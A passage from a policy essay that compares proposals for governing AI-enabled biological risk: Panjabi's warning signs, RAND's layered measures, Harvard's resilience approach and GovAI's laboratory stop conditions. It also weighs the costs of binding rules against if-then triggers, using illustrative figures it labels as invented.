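In the 2023 bird flu case, the preparations were already in place. Hospitals were collecting figures, Cambodia reported its cases promptly, and everyone involved knew that the President could commit money to vaccines. Deciding whether transmission is "sustained" also takes judgment, but epidemiologists can base that judgment on counts of patients and their contacts.

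| Sign | Who could see it | What they could compare it with | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained spread of bird flu between people | Hospitals and health agencies | Emergency-room figures from earlier years | The President, on his advisers' recommendation | Billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments |
| AI lets a non-expert solve an expert's problems | AI companies and evaluators, in part | A few trials with novices | Panjabi names no one | Not stated |
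| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern | DNA suppliers, which usually can't tell whether AI designed it | Apparently no published count of such orders | Panjabi names no one | Tracing, but no action after it |
| AI substantially reduces the experience needed | Researchers who run laboratory trials | One large trial, using models from 2025 | Panjabi names no one | More screening |

Signs of AI risk also differ from signs of the virus because people have an interest in whether they appear. An AI company may lose sales if one does, and an attacker will try to avoid causing one. Panjabi could treat normal emergency-room figures as evidence that the virus was not spreading widely, but officials can't draw the same conclusion from an absence of AI incident reports, which might mean only that companies had not looked.

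Complete triggers would need a response that is separate from the means of detection. The following examples are invented illustrations of the form, and neither Panjabi nor any organisation has proposed them:

- If a trial finds that novices with AI succeed at twice the rate of those without it, the developer limits detailed laboratory advice to vetted users within a week. A government institute then repeats the trial, and lifts the limit if it can't reproduce the result.
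- If a customer with no legitimate use orders a sequence of concern, the supplier holds the order and tells a named agency within a day. The agency has three days to ask AI companies and other suppliers about that customer.
- If AI reduces the practice that beginners need by a quarter, cloud laboratories require an institution to vouch for anyone doing high-risk work remotely. Emergency money for tests and vaccines becomes available without a new vote.

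### RAND's layers and Harvard's resilience

RAND's August report, which Guerra led, recommends nine overlapping measures. Owens groups them by four aims: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attacks. According to ScholarPeer, the analysis covers only events at least about ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic. COVID-19 caused at least seven million reported deaths, so if severity means reported deaths, the report covers attacks that would kill about 70 million people or more.

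RAND sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose AI and biology capabilities are close to America's. Those that governments can most easily obstruct tend to be hard to deter. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, and can hinder an ideological group that no threat would deter. It would mostly fail against a state programme, but a state has more to lose from retaliation.

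Panjabi's three signs are almost entirely about obstruction, so RAND's plan covers attackers that his triggers would miss. Its layers also work when nobody notices that anything has changed. But nine measures cost more than one and compete for attention, and several become less effective if the United States acts alone. Guerra writes that no access controls or warning system will work if they cover "half the globe", and names China in particular as a country America must work with.

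Triggers could fit inside this plan. A government might run a modest version of each layer all the time and strengthen particular layers when a warning sign appeared. For example, Guerra proposes tiered access to biological data, which would let legitimate scientists, but not the general public, use the datasets most open to misuse. A trigger could move a dataset into a stricter tier when tests showed that training on it had made a model more dangerous.

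Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put more weight on what happens after an attack. They call their approach "deterrence by resilience", meaning that if a country detects an outbreak early, treats people quickly and recovers soon, an attacker has less reason to try. Unlike threats of retaliation, this approach doesn't require knowing who the attacker is, which is useful because investigators may take months to establish where a disease came from.

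Resilience should help deter a state that wants a military advantage. It will do less to deter someone who would be satisfied with a smaller disaster, and it can't deter laboratory accidents, because nobody plans them. But it reduces the harm in all these cases, and in natural pandemics. If fears about AI prove exaggerated, the country will still have better vaccines and surveillance, which is probably the best argument for this plan over ones that deal only with AI.

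The plan is also very broad. It extends to drug supply chains, tax credits and the research workforce, and is meant to be treated as a whole. Congress has not yet passed a screening bill and is unlikely to take on everything together, so someone will have to choose what comes first. Triggers would help with quick decisions, such as when to release emergency funds or activate the reserve of companies, but the surveillance network has to be running by then.

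RAND and Harvard agree on a lot, but their agreement is not fully independent. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues base their claim that security measures can support innovation on a 2026 paper that Guerra co-wrote. Beth Cameron, who also co-wrote that paper, contributed to the Harvard report.

### Biosafety and AI for defence

GovAI comes closest to proposing a trigger that someone could use soon. Sudarshan and Hersman want standards for self-driving laboratories, where machines choose and run experiments with little human involvement. The standards would include "stop conditions" under which a laboratory must halt an experiment for review. The laboratory's own instruments could detect the condition, and its managers could halt the experiment. Most of the objections to Panjabi's signs hardly apply here because there are so few steps between detection and action.

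They also want a central registry of incidents and near misses involving AI and biology. The registry could provide the baselines that Panjabi's signs lack, because officials who know how often things normally go wrong can tell when they go wrong more often. People report their own mistakes more readily if they don't expect punishment, so the registry would probably have to be separate from the agency that imposes penalties.

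Their other two priorities concern ordinary incentives. Users would need biosafety certification before using AI models with high-risk biological abilities, and insurers, funders and investors would take safety standards into account. These measures would do little to stop a determined attacker backed by a good institution. Sudarshan and Hersman accept this, and describe biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence rather than a substitute for the other layers.

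Another approach would be to put more effort into using AI for defence, where NTI sees benefits such as faster outbreak detection. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes a British programme, mSCAPE, that analyses genetic material from samples to find and track emerging pathogens. The UK Health Security Agency did not design mSCAPE to find viruses made with AI, but it could help detect unfamiliar ones because its scientists don't have to know exactly what they are looking for. An unexplained pathogen in several samples could also trigger an investigation, whatever its origin, without relying on data from AI companies.

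Prevention still matters even if defences improve, because AI often does little to shorten the slow parts of a response. A computer may design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test it, make it and persuade others to take it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think biology currently favours attackers, since a pathogen copies itself while defenders have to protect everyone.

### The case against binding rules

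Many of the arguments against binding rules come from people who want stronger biosecurity. The Belfer Center paper warns that overreach could slow American medicine and AI. Guerra says that restricting biological data could slow "the science that saves lives". Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say that rigid limits might hold back the tools a country needs to detect and treat a new disease. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has rejected international constraints on similar grounds.

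The worry is serious because legitimate researchers vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose a rule delays one new treatment a year by a month, and each treatment would save 10,000 lives a year. The delays would lead to about 830 deaths a year. If the rule also reduced the annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by one in 10,000, it would save about 700 lives a year on average, slightly fewer than the delays would take. If it reduced the chance by one in 1,000, it would save about 7,000 and be well worth having. Apart from the COVID-19 death toll, these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well enough to be confident whether such a rule would save lives overall.

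Sherwood-Randall and colleagues reply that innovation versus regulation is a false choice. They point to medicines, where federal oversight dates back to 1902 and has helped companies win the public's trust. This is a fair answer to people who think any rule would destroy an industry. But the same report recommends faster clinical trials and regulatory reviews, so they evidently think regulation has slowed medicine too. It is easier to defend their narrower claim that good design can reduce the burden of rules, and that some rules, such as requiring DNA companies to screen their orders, impose little burden anyway.

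Triggers could be a compromise between opponents and supporters of regulation. Congress could pass a strict rule now but have it take effect only when an agreed sign appeared. In the example, the country would avoid the 830 deaths while the risk stayed low, and would have the rule ready if the risk grew tenfold. Like Karnofsky's if-then commitments, this should appeal to people who doubt the danger. But like any restriction imposed after release, the rule would come too late for model weights or datasets that people had already downloaded.
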